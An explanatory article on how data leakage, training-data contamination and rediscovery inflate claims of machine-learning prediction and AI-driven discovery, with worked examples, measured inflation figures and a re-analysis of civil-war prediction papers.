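# Leakage and contamination as sources of inflated claims of AI-driven scientific discovery

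## What leakage, contamination and rediscovery mean

In machine learning, a program called a model adjusts itself to past cases until it can make predictions about others. Researchers in fields from genetics to political science use such models as scientific instruments. More recently, they have also begun to ask large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, for new results. Leakage, contamination and rediscovery are three ways in which the results of this work can look better than they are. Leakage occurs when a model receives information about the answers it is supposed to predict. Contamination occurs when the text a language model learned from includes test questions or their answers. A rediscovery is a correct result that someone else had already found.

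The claim that a model predicts well is easily confused with the claim that a system found something new. A test score can support the first but cannot establish the second, because novelty depends on what other people had already done. Leakage undermines the claim to predict well, while contamination and rediscovery undermine the claim to novelty, though contamination can also make a test score unreliable. Often only one of the claims is affected. A screening tool can have an inflated score without anyone claiming that it found something new, and a proof remains valid even if someone else found it forty years earlier.

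### Why the test data must stay unseen

Suppose a hospital has the records of 100 patients who had no diagnosis of high blood pressure at the start of last year, and it knows which of them were diagnosed by the end. A researcher trains a model on 80 of the records, including the outcomes. These 80 are the training set, and the other 20 are the test set. For each patient in the test set, the model predicts the outcome from the patient's measurements alone, and the researcher compares the prediction with what happened.

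The researcher holds 20 patients back because a model can memorize the data it was trained on. In an interview for Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, the data scientist Claudia Perlich described the worst case, a model that reproduces its training data perfectly and is useless on anything new. This is called overfitting. A test on only 20 patients is unreliable, so researchers with little data often use cross-validation. Here the researcher would divide the 100 patients into five groups of 20, train a model on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been used as the test once. Each patient then has a prediction from a model that was trained without that patient.

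A common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Say two test patients who later developed high blood pressure got risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two who stayed healthy got 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the model ranks the ill patient higher in three (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

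That 0.75 is useful only as an estimate of how well the model would do with new patients. The test patients can stand in for new ones as long as nothing about them has shaped the model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for biomedical and applied researchers, point out that a test set used to choose between models has become part of development. They construct an example with 60 patients, random labels and 10,000 measurements of pure noise, some of which will match the labels by luck. If the researcher picks the best-matching measurements using all 60 patients and only then cross-validates, accuracy is 93.3%. If the picking is redone within each training portion, accuracy is 51.7%, about what a coin toss would get, which is correct because the measurements contain no information about the labels.

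### Science, products and contests

How much leakage matters depends on what a model's score is used for. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) uses the term ML-based science for research that makes a scientific claim with a machine-learning model's performance as its evidence. Such research might claim that economic and political data make civil wars predictable, or that a tissue image reveals a gene mutation, and the argument for either claim depends entirely on the score.

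Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish the use of machine learning in science from its use in products and modeling contests. A company can test a model on a small scale in real use, and often needs only a rough idea of its performance, while a scientific claim may depend on a small difference between two models. In a contest, an independent organizer prepares the data and withholds the test answers. Most scientists have access to the whole dataset while they build the model, and a lot of leakage starts this way.

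Contests also reward a high score regardless of how the entrant gets it. Perlich told Data Skeptic about a Siemens Medical contest to detect breast cancer from medical images. Her team noticed that adding the patient's ID number, which was supposedly random, improved performance by about 30 percent. The organizers had pooled patients from four locations, including a screening facility with very little cancer and a treatment facility with a great deal, and the ID numbers revealed the location. The contest's rules allowed using the ID, though some rivals called it cheating. The improvement would be worthless as evidence that the images reveal cancer. Perlich was sure that the model picked up much of the same signal even without the ID, because each site's machines produced their own level of gray.

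### Leakage and its neighbors

The usual definition of leakage comes from *Leakage in data mining* (2012), in which Kaufman and colleagues define it as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to predict) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". A model needs some information that bears on the target to predict anything. Leakage occurs when the model receives information during development that it would not have when making the prediction the claim is about. Kaufman and colleagues therefore start from an explicit statement of the modeling goal, and then require a strict separation between learning and predicting.

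Baygin and colleagues define leakage relative to the time of the prediction, the population and the intended use. The same variable can therefore be acceptable in one study and cause leakage in another, so no list of forbidden variables can apply to every study.

Kapoor and Narayanan instead define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This definition covers mostly the same errors but is somewhat broader. Their taxonomy of eight types includes unrepresentative test sets, such as one in an autism study that left out borderline cases, even though the model need not receive any information about the answers that way. It also includes studies with no test set at all, which they call a textbook example of overfitting. Any count of affected papers that relies on the taxonomy includes both.

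Inflation is the score with leakage minus the score without it. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a comparison across 2,047 datasets, found that it ranged from under 0.005 to more than 0.07 in AUC, depending on the leakage mechanism. Finding a leak is therefore a reason to recompute the score, but it does not show what the new score will be.

Researchers whose work contains a leak usually believe their results, so a leak does not imply fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. On the Princeton University project page for *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that no researcher is immune, and Narayanan admits to several reproducibility failures of his own. They add that such a failure does not make a claim wrong, but means that the evidence is insufficient or that the claim holds more narrowly than stated.

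Leakage differs from a coding bug, which makes code do something its author did not intend. Leaky code often does what its author intended, such as rescaling all 100 patients' measurements together before splitting them into training and test sets. Some bugs cause leakage, but many do not. Rerunning the code is a poor check for either, because it produces the same wrong number.

Overfitting is the problem most similar to leakage, and confusing the two does the most harm because the usual check for overfitting, testing on held-out data, does not detect leakage. An overfitted model does well on its training set and badly on a sound test set. With leakage, as Perlich stressed to Data Skeptic, the test set has the same flaw as the training set, so the model does well on both.

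### Contamination and rediscovery

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close paraphrases in a model's training data. It can happen with large language models because their developers train them on text from many sources, and other people later test them with questions that may have been in that text. Contamination does not prove that a given answer came from the training data, because the model might have solved the problem anyway.

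Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not reliably prevent leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tested language models on predicting US Supreme Court cases, basketball salaries and stock rankings as if from an earlier date. With ordinary prompting, the models relied substantially on later knowledge, even when the prompt included explicit instructions about the date.

Rediscovery occurs when a system produces a correct result that others had already found, whether or not it had access to their work. It involves no fault in the model, the data or the test. The error is announcing the result as new. Finding that error requires a search of the existing literature, because inspecting the training and test sets cannot reveal it.

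### Three hard cases

Ye and colleagues built a model to predict high blood pressure from statewide health records, and it reached an AUC of 0.870 on unseen data from the following year. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) reported from the study's appendix that five of the six most important features were drugs for lowering blood pressure. The test data were properly separate, but doctors prescribe these drugs after finding the disease, so the model may have been identifying people who already had high blood pressure but had no diagnosis in their records. This is leakage because the claim was about people who would newly develop the disease.

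It is unknown how much the drug inputs inflated the AUC for predicting high blood pressure. Doctors also prescribe some of these drugs for heart failure, so a prescription doesn't prove that a patient has high blood pressure, and the critics asked for a corrected AUC but did not compute one. They did measure a similar effect in a model that predicted which Covid patients would be admitted to intensive care. Its inputs included mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after admission. Removing that input lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and lowered precision, the share of flagged patients who were admitted to intensive care, from 0.49 to 0.17.

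A feature that counts as leakage under one claim can be legitimate under another. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues accept that the drug features would work in a prediction contest. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney-disease models, describes many whose inputs include the laboratory values doctors use to define the disease. Those models can be useful for sorting current patients automatically, but their high scores are not evidence that they can predict the disease early.

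If each patient has two scans, a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate this problem in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* with four imaginary people and a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person contributes ten records. If the data are split by record, the model can be trained on nine records from the slower healthy person, all labeled "healthy", and tested on the tenth. Accuracy is 100%, because identifying the person is enough to give the right diagnosis. If the data are split by person, the model has no earlier records of the person being tested, and it misclassifies the slower healthy person as ill and the faster patient as healthy. Accuracy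 drops to roughly 50%.

If a study claims that its model can diagnose new patients, the second scan is leakage, and the study needs a group split, which puts all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set. Saeb and colleagues also describe a use for which the overlap is legitimate. A model meant to predict a known patient's future state will have that person's earlier scans available, so it can be trained on them as long as it is tested only on later ones.

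Splitting by patient does not solve every problem, as M. A. Little argued in a published response, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. In the breast-cancer contest, for instance, each patient's data could be kept on one side of the split, and a model could still recognize the treatment facility's machines on both sides. Whether that matters depends on the claim, and it undermines a claim that the model will work at a fifth location.

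A theorem is the hardest of the three to fit under the definitions because it has no test set and no AUC. A language model prompted in English might produce a correct proof of a statement its users believe to be open, when its training data included a proof published in a Russian journal in 1974. This is contamination because a translation is a close paraphrase, though a search of the data for matching English sentences would miss it. The theorem is still true and usable, but the claim that the system discovered it is false. The proof also no longer supports the claim that the system can prove theorems of that difficulty unaided. That claim could still be true, since the model may have worked out the argument independently.

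If the journal had survived only on paper, in a library that never digitized it, and no account of the proof had entered the training data, there would be no contamination. The result would still be a rediscovery, so the claim to novelty would still fail, but the evidence of ability would be intact. If instead the Russian paper had been in the data but the model's proof took an entirely different approach, the theorem would be old but the proof might well be new, and an accurate announcement would have to state both. Telling these situations apart requires provenance, a record of what the system had learned from and what its users had given or shown it before it produced the result. Without that record, a reader with a good library can establish that the theorem is old, but not whether the model copied the proof.

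## How test information reaches a model, and how much it adds

A reader who has a prediction study's code and data can usually work out how test information reached the model. Kapoor and Narayanan sort the possible routes into eight types. Four come from failing to keep the test set separate while building the model: having no test set, preprocessing the training and test data together, selecting features using both, and leaving duplicates in the dataset. The fifth is using an input that gives away the answer. In the other three, the test set does not represent what the study makes a claim about, because it comes from the wrong period, is not independent of the training records, or leaves out part of the population.

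### Test data used while building the model

A study with no test set reports how well a model fits the data it learned from, and that fit can be perfect even when there is no real pattern to learn. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed this with 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 from tumors and 22 normal, each measured for the activity of 2,000 genes. They shuffled the labels at random, so that the genes no longer had anything to do with the diagnosis, and trained a classifier on the result. Over 20 such shuffles, the classifier made no errors on its training samples. With 2,000 measurements to choose from and only 62 labels to match, a model can nearly always find some combination that fits.

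Preprocessing is whatever researchers do to the data before training, such as rescaling measurements or filling in missing values. If they do it before splitting the data, the test records affect the training records, or vice versa. Some steps leak very little. Rescaling 100 patients' blood pressure by the average of all 100, instead of the average of the 80 in the training set, changes each number slightly and reveals nobody's diagnosis. Filling in missing values, known as imputation, can leak much more. Many methods estimate a missing value from the other columns of the table, and if one of those columns is the outcome, the estimate contains information about it. Kapoor and Narayanan found that Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed the training and test data together in a study of civil war. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this, the study's complex models no longer did better than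 logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

Oversampling is riskier still. When one outcome is rare, researchers often copy the rare cases until both outcomes are equally common. In a dataset of 100 healthy patients and 20 ill ones, each ill patient would appear five times after copying. If the researcher then puts a random 20% of the rows in the test set, the chance that a test row from an ill patient has no copy in the training set is about 0.2⁴, or one in 625. The model can therefore recognize practically every ill patient in the test set.

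Feature selection means choosing which of many measured variables the model will use. Baygin and colleagues used pure noise to illustrate the leak that comes from doing this on all the data, and the same leak affected published cancer research. Ambroise and McLachlan wrote their paper because several groups had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumors with almost no error. They compared selecting the genes once, on all the samples, with selecting them again within each round of cross-validation.

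Selecting genes on all the colon samples gave an error rate of 6.5% with only three genes. Selecting them within each cross-validation round gave about 15% and required more than seven genes. For 72 leukemia samples, the same change raised the error from zero to about 5%. These genes contain real information about the disease, so the leak only made a good result look better. The genes had no real relationship to the shuffled labels, so the leak produced that entire result. Selecting 128 genes on all the samples gave a cross-validated error close to zero, while the corrected procedures gave between 40% and 45%.

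Duplicates are the easiest type of leakage to quantify. Suppose 20% of the test items also appear in the training set, the model has memorized them, and its accuracy on unseen items is 70%. It gets all of the duplicates and 70% of the rest right, so its reported accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, or 76%, which is inflated by 6 percentage points.

If a share *d* of the test items are memorized duplicates and the model's true accuracy is *a*, the inflation is *d* × (1 − *a*). If 20% of the items are duplicates, a model that guesses between two answers, with a true accuracy of 50%, gains 10 points, while a model with a true accuracy of 95% gains only 1. Duplicates therefore help weak models most and make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is. The formula assumes that the model remembers every duplicate and that the duplicates are as hard as the other items. A model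 that remembers only some of the duplicates gains less.

A researcher can also misuse the test set after training, by testing several models and reporting only the best. None of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types describes this exactly, but it breaks the same rule as the errors above. Suppose the labels of 200 test items are coin flips, and a researcher tests 20 models that guess independently. Each model gets 100 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07 items, or 3.54 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the best model is 50 + 1.87 × 3.54 = 56.6%.

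With 100 useless models, the best would score about 58.9%. With 20 models and 2,000 test items, it would score about 52.1%. A larger test set therefore protects well against this error, and trying more models increases it only slowly. Baygin and colleagues give the equivalent figure for models that work. If 50 models each have a true accuracy of 86%, the best score on 200 items will average 91.2%. Both calculations assume that the models err independently. Real models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same items, so the best model's lead is usually smaller.

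### Inputs that give away the answer

Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate illegitimate features with the blood-pressure-lowering drugs in Ye and colleagues' model. They do not divide this type of leakage any further, but they ask researchers to justify every input, because a single bad one among hundreds can be enough to cause leakage.

Images can contain such inputs even if no one deliberately added them. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) mentions rulers, pen markings and treatment devices that appear in medical images. If doctors mostly place a ruler beside growths they already suspect, a model can learn to detect the ruler.

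Target encoding can turn a legitimate input into an illegitimate one. Models handle numbers more easily than names, so researchers often replace a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the records in that category. If 30% of the training patients in a postcode became ill, the model receives 0.3. This is fine as long as the average comes from training records alone. If the researcher computes it from all the records, the number the model receives for each test patient partly reflects that patient's outcome. In a postcode with two patients, that outcome counts for half of the average.

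### Test data that do not match the claim

Temporal leakage occurs when a model that is supposed to predict the future learns from data later than the data in its test. A bank that splits a year's card payments at random trains its model on some of December's frauds and tests it on some of June's. In use, the model would have to catch new kinds of fraud after training only on old ones. The test score will therefore be too high if the methods of fraud changed during the year, even if all the inputs are legitimate and no record appears twice.

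Training and test records are dependent when they come from the same patient, as with two scans of one person, and the problem gets much worse when each patient contributes dozens of records. A brain scan is a three-dimensional image, and researchers often cut it into two-dimensional slices to have more examples for training. Yagis and colleagues gave 200 people random labels, "Alzheimer's disease" or "healthy", and trained three neural networks on slices of their scans. When they split the slices at random, slices from one person could be in both sets, and the networks reached test accuracies between 94% and 96% by learning to recognize people. When they split the slices by person, accuracy was between 49% and 53%, which is what random labels should give.

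Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in recordings of the brain's electrical activity (*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*). They cut each recording into two-second segments, so five minutes of recording gave about 150 segments from one person. Splitting the segments at random strongly overestimated how well a model would recognize Alzheimer's disease in new people. The practice is hard to rule out even in recent work. In the systematic review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, about 31% of the studies used slices or patches of images, and few of those that trained neural networks this way reported splitting by person.

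Records can also be related without coming from the same person. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of proteins, which belong to families with similar members. If a random split puts members of one family in both the training and test sets, a model can predict a test protein's function from its resemblance to relatives in the training set. They add that no general solution exists, because researchers often don't know which of their records are related.

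Sampling bias, the last of the eight types, makes a test easier or narrower than the claim. One example is the autism study that left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. The colon data are another. The diagnosis of six of the 62 samples was in doubt, and when Ambroise and McLachlan removed them, the inflation from gene selection almost disappeared. But they warned that if researchers delete every sample that is hard to classify, the error should be close to zero whichever genes they use.

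Location can bias a test in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work by Zech and colleagues on models that detect pneumonia in images from one hospital but do worse on images from another, because the hospitals produce images slightly differently. As with the four sites in the breast-cancer contest, this undermines a claim that a model works in hospitals generally, but not a claim about the hospital where researchers tested it.

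### Measuring the inflation

A taxonomy lists possible errors but doesn't show which ones matter most. Two studies from 2026 compared several of them by running the same analysis with and without each leak.

Simon Roth collected 2,047 public two-class classification datasets for *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. Half have fewer than about 1,900 rows, and the typical dataset has 18 features. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct five-fold cross-validation, then repeated it with one deliberate error, keeping the data split and random choices the same. Most runs used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, or random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. Roth also ran correct analyses that differed only in their random choices, and concluded that a difference below 0.003 could be due to chance.

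Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, used far fewer datasets, six public and two artificial, but controlled the leaks more closely. Sharma tested five kinds of leak with three kinds of model on five random splits of each dataset, which gave 600 paired comparisons. Results from the same dataset resemble each other, so these comparisons are not independent. Sharma therefore averaged them within each dataset and based the statistics on eight averages for each kind of leak.

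To isolate the effect of target encoding, Sharma added a meaningless category to each dataset, with about five rows per group, and averaged the labels in each group, including the test labels. For feature selection, Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise and, in the leaky version, chose the best columns using all the labels. For duplicates, Sharma copied 20% of the test rows into the training set. Target encoding added 2.42 points (hundredths of AUC), feature selection 1.93 and duplicates 1.52. All three effects were statistically significant, but the uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 4.89 points for target encoding.

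| Error | Change in AUC, Roth | Change in AUC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all the data together | 0.000 | −0.0001 |
| Filling in missing values from all the data | no separate figure | −0.001 |
| Selecting features on all the data | +0.001 in ordinary datasets, +0.018 in those with many features per row | +0.019 |
| Target encoding on all the data | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Duplicates of test rows in the training set | +0.013 to +0.026 (10% duplicates) | +0.015 (20% duplicates) |
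| Picking the best of 10 models on test data | +0.040 | not tested |
| Picking the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 | not tested |
| Ignoring real changes over time | +0.023 | not tested |

Where the two studies overlap, both found that rescaling before the split, the error textbooks warn against most often, made practically no difference. In Roth's experiments, no preprocessing step of this kind raised the score by more than 0.005, and a chain of three lowered it by 0.007. Sharma's imputation used only the median of each column and did not use the outcome, so its near-zero result does not show that more elaborate methods that use the outcome are safe. The errors that inflated the score were those that gave the model access to test labels or whole test rows.

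The largest figures in the table come from picking the model with the highest test score out of 10. Roth compared that model with one drawn at random from the same pool. The highest-scoring model is often truly better, so part of the 0.040 gap is a real difference. To estimate how much was luck, Roth trained models with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, and assumed that any differences between those models were pure chance. On that assumption, luck made up about 90% of the gap in datasets of typical size, but only about 10% at 10,000 rows.

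The 0.045 figure for seeds is also uncertain. In another of Roth's experiments, picking the best of 10 seeds added only 0.016 for random forests, and picking the best of 100 added 0.026. It added nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model with every seed. Roth develops a software package designed to prevent such errors and declares this interest, but ran the experiments with a different, widely used package.

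The figure for time comes from only 14 datasets, all that Roth could find with real timestamps apart from currency prices. For each, Roth compared a random split with one that always trained on earlier rows and tested on later ones, adjusting for the second method's smaller training sets. The average gap was 0.023, but only 8 of the 14 datasets had a positive gap. For credit-card fraud data, the gap was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 in the full set of 284,000. Across 92 sets of currency prices, where past prices should be of little use in predicting future ones, the average gap was slightly below zero, which suggests that the comparison does not create gaps by itself.

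A reader can't add up the figures for individual errors to get the total inflation in a study with several. Roth combined four errors in one analysis, and in 92% of the datasets the total inflation was smaller than the sum of the inflation from each error alone.

### Sample size and capacity

Roth also cut down larger datasets to see how inflation changes with size. At 50 rows, picking the best model on test data added 0.115 to the AUC, picking the best seed added 0.137, and oversampling before the split added 0.247. At 2,000 rows, the same errors added 0.053, 0.059 and 0.069. Rescaling added only 0.005 even at 50 rows.

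These errors shrink in larger datasets for different reasons. Picking the best of several test scores inflates the result because scores vary by chance, and they vary less when the test set is larger. Copied rows matter less in a large dataset because the model has learned most of what it needs from legitimate rows and gains little by memorizing individual ones.

Roth concludes that inflation from picking seeds has vanished by 5,000 rows, where it was 0.007. That threshold is doubtful. Roth's explanation implies that inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it should have fallen from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000. The actual drop was much steeper, but the data also changed, from 239 datasets to a group of 152 larger ones, and that change may explain some of the drop.

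Across all 2,047 datasets, the inflation from picking the best model had almost no correlation with the number of rows (−0.04). Cutting down a single dataset changes little besides its size, but different datasets also vary in how hard the task is and how much the candidate models disagree. Roth therefore advises preventing leaks regardless of dataset size.

The effect of duplicates depends on the model's capacity to fit individual records. Logistic regression has few parameters, and one extra row hardly changes them. A nearest-neighbor model stores every training row and classifies a new row by the most similar ones, so a test row with a copy in the training set is matched to that copy. An unrestricted decision tree keeps splitting the data until it fits every training row. In Roth's experiments, inflation from duplicates, relative to how much it varied between datasets, increased in roughly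 that order, from logistic regression to decision trees. When 5% of rows had duplicates, inflation was 0.011 higher for decision trees than for logistic regression, and at 30% it was 0.064 higher.

A model can predict well even if its capacity to memorize single rows is limited. XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, often predicts very well, but its default settings limit how closely it can fit single rows, and duplicates inflated its scores less than those of random forests. Neither study tested neural networks. Roth expects them to be at least as vulnerable as random forests if researchers do nothing to limit memorization.

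A flexible model gains more than a simple one from some leaks but less from others. Sharma found that duplicates added 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression. Feature selection added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and nearest neighbors but only 0.74 for random forests, possibly because a forest can ignore useless columns that the others have to use. No fixed deduction for a given error would therefore be right for all models.

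### Why the averages are too low for many studies

Both studies mostly used tables with many more rows than columns, whose rows the researchers could treat as unrelated. In half of Sharma's datasets, the models also reached an AUC above 0.98 without any leak, so they had almost no room to improve. Target encoding added 2.42 points on average, but practically nothing on a wine dataset, where the correct AUC was 0.997, and 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where it was 0.703. The inflation was smaller with larger groups, because each row's own label made up a smaller part of the group's average. In a separate test with logistic regression, it was 5.87 points with about two rows per group and 0.61 with 50.

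Medical and biological datasets often have far more features than rows. In Roth's collection, selecting features on all the data was harmless in ordinary datasets. In the 49 with more than one feature for every ten rows, it added 0.018 on average, and up to 0.10 where features were about as numerous as rows. The colon data had 32 genes for every sample, and the same error could produce a nearly perfect result from random labels. Roth's overall average therefore understates the error that mattered most in those studies.

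Even rescaling can inflate accuracy if the data come in batches. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with 240 records from four laboratory batches, each with its own measurement shift and proportion of ill patients. Accuracy was 88.3% when all the records were rescaled together and 82.5% when rescaling was done within the training portions. They chose the numbers to teach the mechanism, so the example shows that the error can matter but not how often it does.

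The averages include almost no grouped data, such as datasets with several rows per person, and this is their largest gap. Sharma did not test grouped data, and Roth could test only one such dataset, on clicks on advertisements, where ignoring the groups added 0.01. Public datasets usually lack the columns that identify people, because these are removed before release. Some of Roth's other datasets may therefore contain several rows per person without anyone being able to tell. If so, the random split used as the correct version already has a leak, and the comparison cannot detect it. Repeating the cross-validation or cutting recordings into shorter segments does not help, because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, 600 segments from 30 people are still evidence about only 30 people.

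Yagis and colleagues measured how ignoring the groups affects accuracy with real diagnoses. For 100 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people, splitting by person gave accuracies between 66% and 69%, while splitting by slice gave between 94% and 99%. On ten smaller sets of 34 people each, drawn from the same data, splitting by person gave only 54% to 57%, as one would expect with so few people to learn from. Splitting by slice still gave about 99% for all three networks, at least as high as with the full 200 people. The networks overfit heavily, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this might have raised accuracy on new people and narrowed the gap.

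## How many studies are affected, and what the counts show

The survey by Kapoor and Narayanan is the usual source for a figure on how much research is affected by leakage. They looked for reviews in which researchers had checked work in their own field for errors, and added up the papers those reviewers had faulted. They present their total as a lower bound because fields use different names for the same errors, which made a systematic search difficult. They also expect the total to be too low because most of the reviewers read only the papers, and an error in the code may not be apparent from the text.

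The count of affected papers has changed twice. The 2022 preprint from Princeton University listed 329 papers, from 20 reviews in 17 fields. The article that followed in 2023 listed 294, from 22 reviews in 17 fields. The online table on the project page lists 648, from 41 reviews in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan last updated the table in May 2024, and the page still showed that date in July 2026.

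The total fell in 2023 because of corrections to two rows. The preprint listed all 62 papers on COVID-19 imaging and all 30 on computer security as affected, while the later figures are 16 and 22. The supposed lower bound was therefore too high in at least two rows. The corrections remove 54 papers and two newly added reviews contribute 19, which accounts exactly for the difference of 35. The preprint's table also recorded problems such as poor data and badly chosen metrics, so the original figures may have included papers whose faults had nothing to do with leakage. The old figures spread anyway, and a forum post, *What we know about machine learning's replication crisis*, cites computer security and radiology as fields where every tested paper had flaws.

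Nor does the rise to 648 mean that leakage became more common. Some of the reviews added by 2024 are old, including one from 2001 on family relations, which found that none of 15 papers had a separate test set. One review of papers on predicting court decisions supplies 156 of the 648, almost a quarter of the total. The share of affected papers also varies a lot between reviews, as a few rows from the online table show:

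| Subject of the review | Papers examined | Papers affected | Errors listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging | 17 | 17 | Related records in training and test sets |
| Predicting court decisions | 171 | 156 | Illegitimate inputs, temporal leakage, related records |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 | Feature selection on all the data |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 | No test set, preprocessing on all the data |
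| COVID-19 imaging | 62 | 16 | No test set, duplicates, sampling bias |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 | Temporal leakage |
| Recordings of brain activity | 122 | 18 | Related records in training and test sets |

Only 20 of the 41 rows give the number of papers the reviewers examined. In those rows, the reviewers faulted 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. Without the court-decision papers, the figure is 404 of 843, or 48%. The other 21 rows list only affected papers, and seven of them list just one, such as Ye and colleagues' study of high blood pressure. In the whole table, 79 of the 648 papers are in rows where the only listed fault is the lack of a test set, which many researchers would call overfitting.

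### The civil-war papers

Most of the reviews list errors without checking whether the papers' conclusions still hold after correction. Kapoor and Narayanan checked this in one field, civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. Their search found 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and tested the predictions on separate data, and 12 of the 15 came with complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the text and code of those 12 and redid the analysis wherever they found an error.

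They found errors in four papers, all published in top-ten journals of political science and international relations. These were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

The first was the 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, who compared a random forest with three logistic regressions from earlier research. Their test set covered the years after 2000 and had 896 records, 19 of which were outbreaks of war. More than 95% of the test set's values were missing, which the paper did not mention, and 70 of the model's 90 variables had no values at all. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with a method that used the outcome as an input, so the filled-in values depended on whether a war had broken out.

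This leak helped the random forest much more than it helped logistic regression. One of the forest's most important inputs was agricultural exports as a share of the economy. For records of peace, the filled-in values were concentrated in a narrow range, and a forest can learn that values in that range indicate peace. Logistic regression has one weight for each input, so its predicted risk can only rise or fall steadily as exports increase, and it can't treat a narrow range differently from the values on both sides of it.

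Kapoor and Narayanan also simulated the error. They generated 1,000 cases of war and 1,000 of peace, with a single input whose average was one standard deviation higher for war. The best possible rule for such data is right about 69% of the time. They then deleted a growing share of the values, up to 95%, and filled the gaps the way Muchlinski and colleagues had. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

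Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) inherited the leak because they reused the filled-in dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released. Wang also used a form of cross-validation that mixed earlier and later years. Aaron Kaufman (not the Kaufman who defined leakage), Kraft and Sen (2019) mixed the years too, but their main error was using several counts of civil wars in progress as inputs to predict whether a country would have a civil war in a given year.

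| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (accuracy) | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

After correction, the complex model loses its large advantage in the first three papers. In the fourth, its lead over logistic regression shrinks only from 0.3 to 0.2 percentage points, and the remaining lead amounts to about 13 of 6,610 records. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their summary that the complex model no longer outperforms logistic regression, which is more clear-cut than this result. A comparison with a simpler rule weakens the paper's claim more. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had compared their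 models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan tried a rule that predicts whatever happened the year before. It was right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

Both papers mixed years across their training and test data. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained Wang's best model only on the years before 1988 and tested it on later ones, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.77, no better than any of the three logistic regressions. The same change made no substantial difference to the comparison in Kaufman, Kraft and Sen's paper.

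The re-analysis is strong evidence against the claim that complex models predict civil war far better than logistic regression, but it can't show that logistic regression is better. The test set has only 19 wars, so the margin of error for an AUC of 0.64 is about 0.14 in either direction by a standard approximation, and the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 could easily be chance. Kapoor and Narayanan criticize the field for neglecting this uncertainty. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. In one of the papers without a leak, by Blair and Sambanis, the test set had 11 outbreaks of war, and the reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

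The error rate in this field depends heavily on which papers one counts. Four of the 12 papers had errors, including every paper that made the striking claim. The errors in three of the four trace back to one faulty dataset, so they are not independent evidence of how often researchers make this mistake. The mistake was also hard to find. Two critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' methods missed it, including one by Wang, whose own comparison used the faulty data. It was still present in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply.

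### From the counts to a crisis

When Kapoor and Narayanan speak of a reproducibility crisis, they count a finding as reproducible only if its code and data are available and the analysis is correct. The four civil-war papers fail that standard even though anyone can run their code and get roughly the published numbers.

They use the word "crisis" for two reasons. Nearly every field that has systematically studied its own errors has found the same common ones, often in most of the papers, and no remedy is yet in use across fields. They infer that other fields adopting machine learning are likely to have similar problems.

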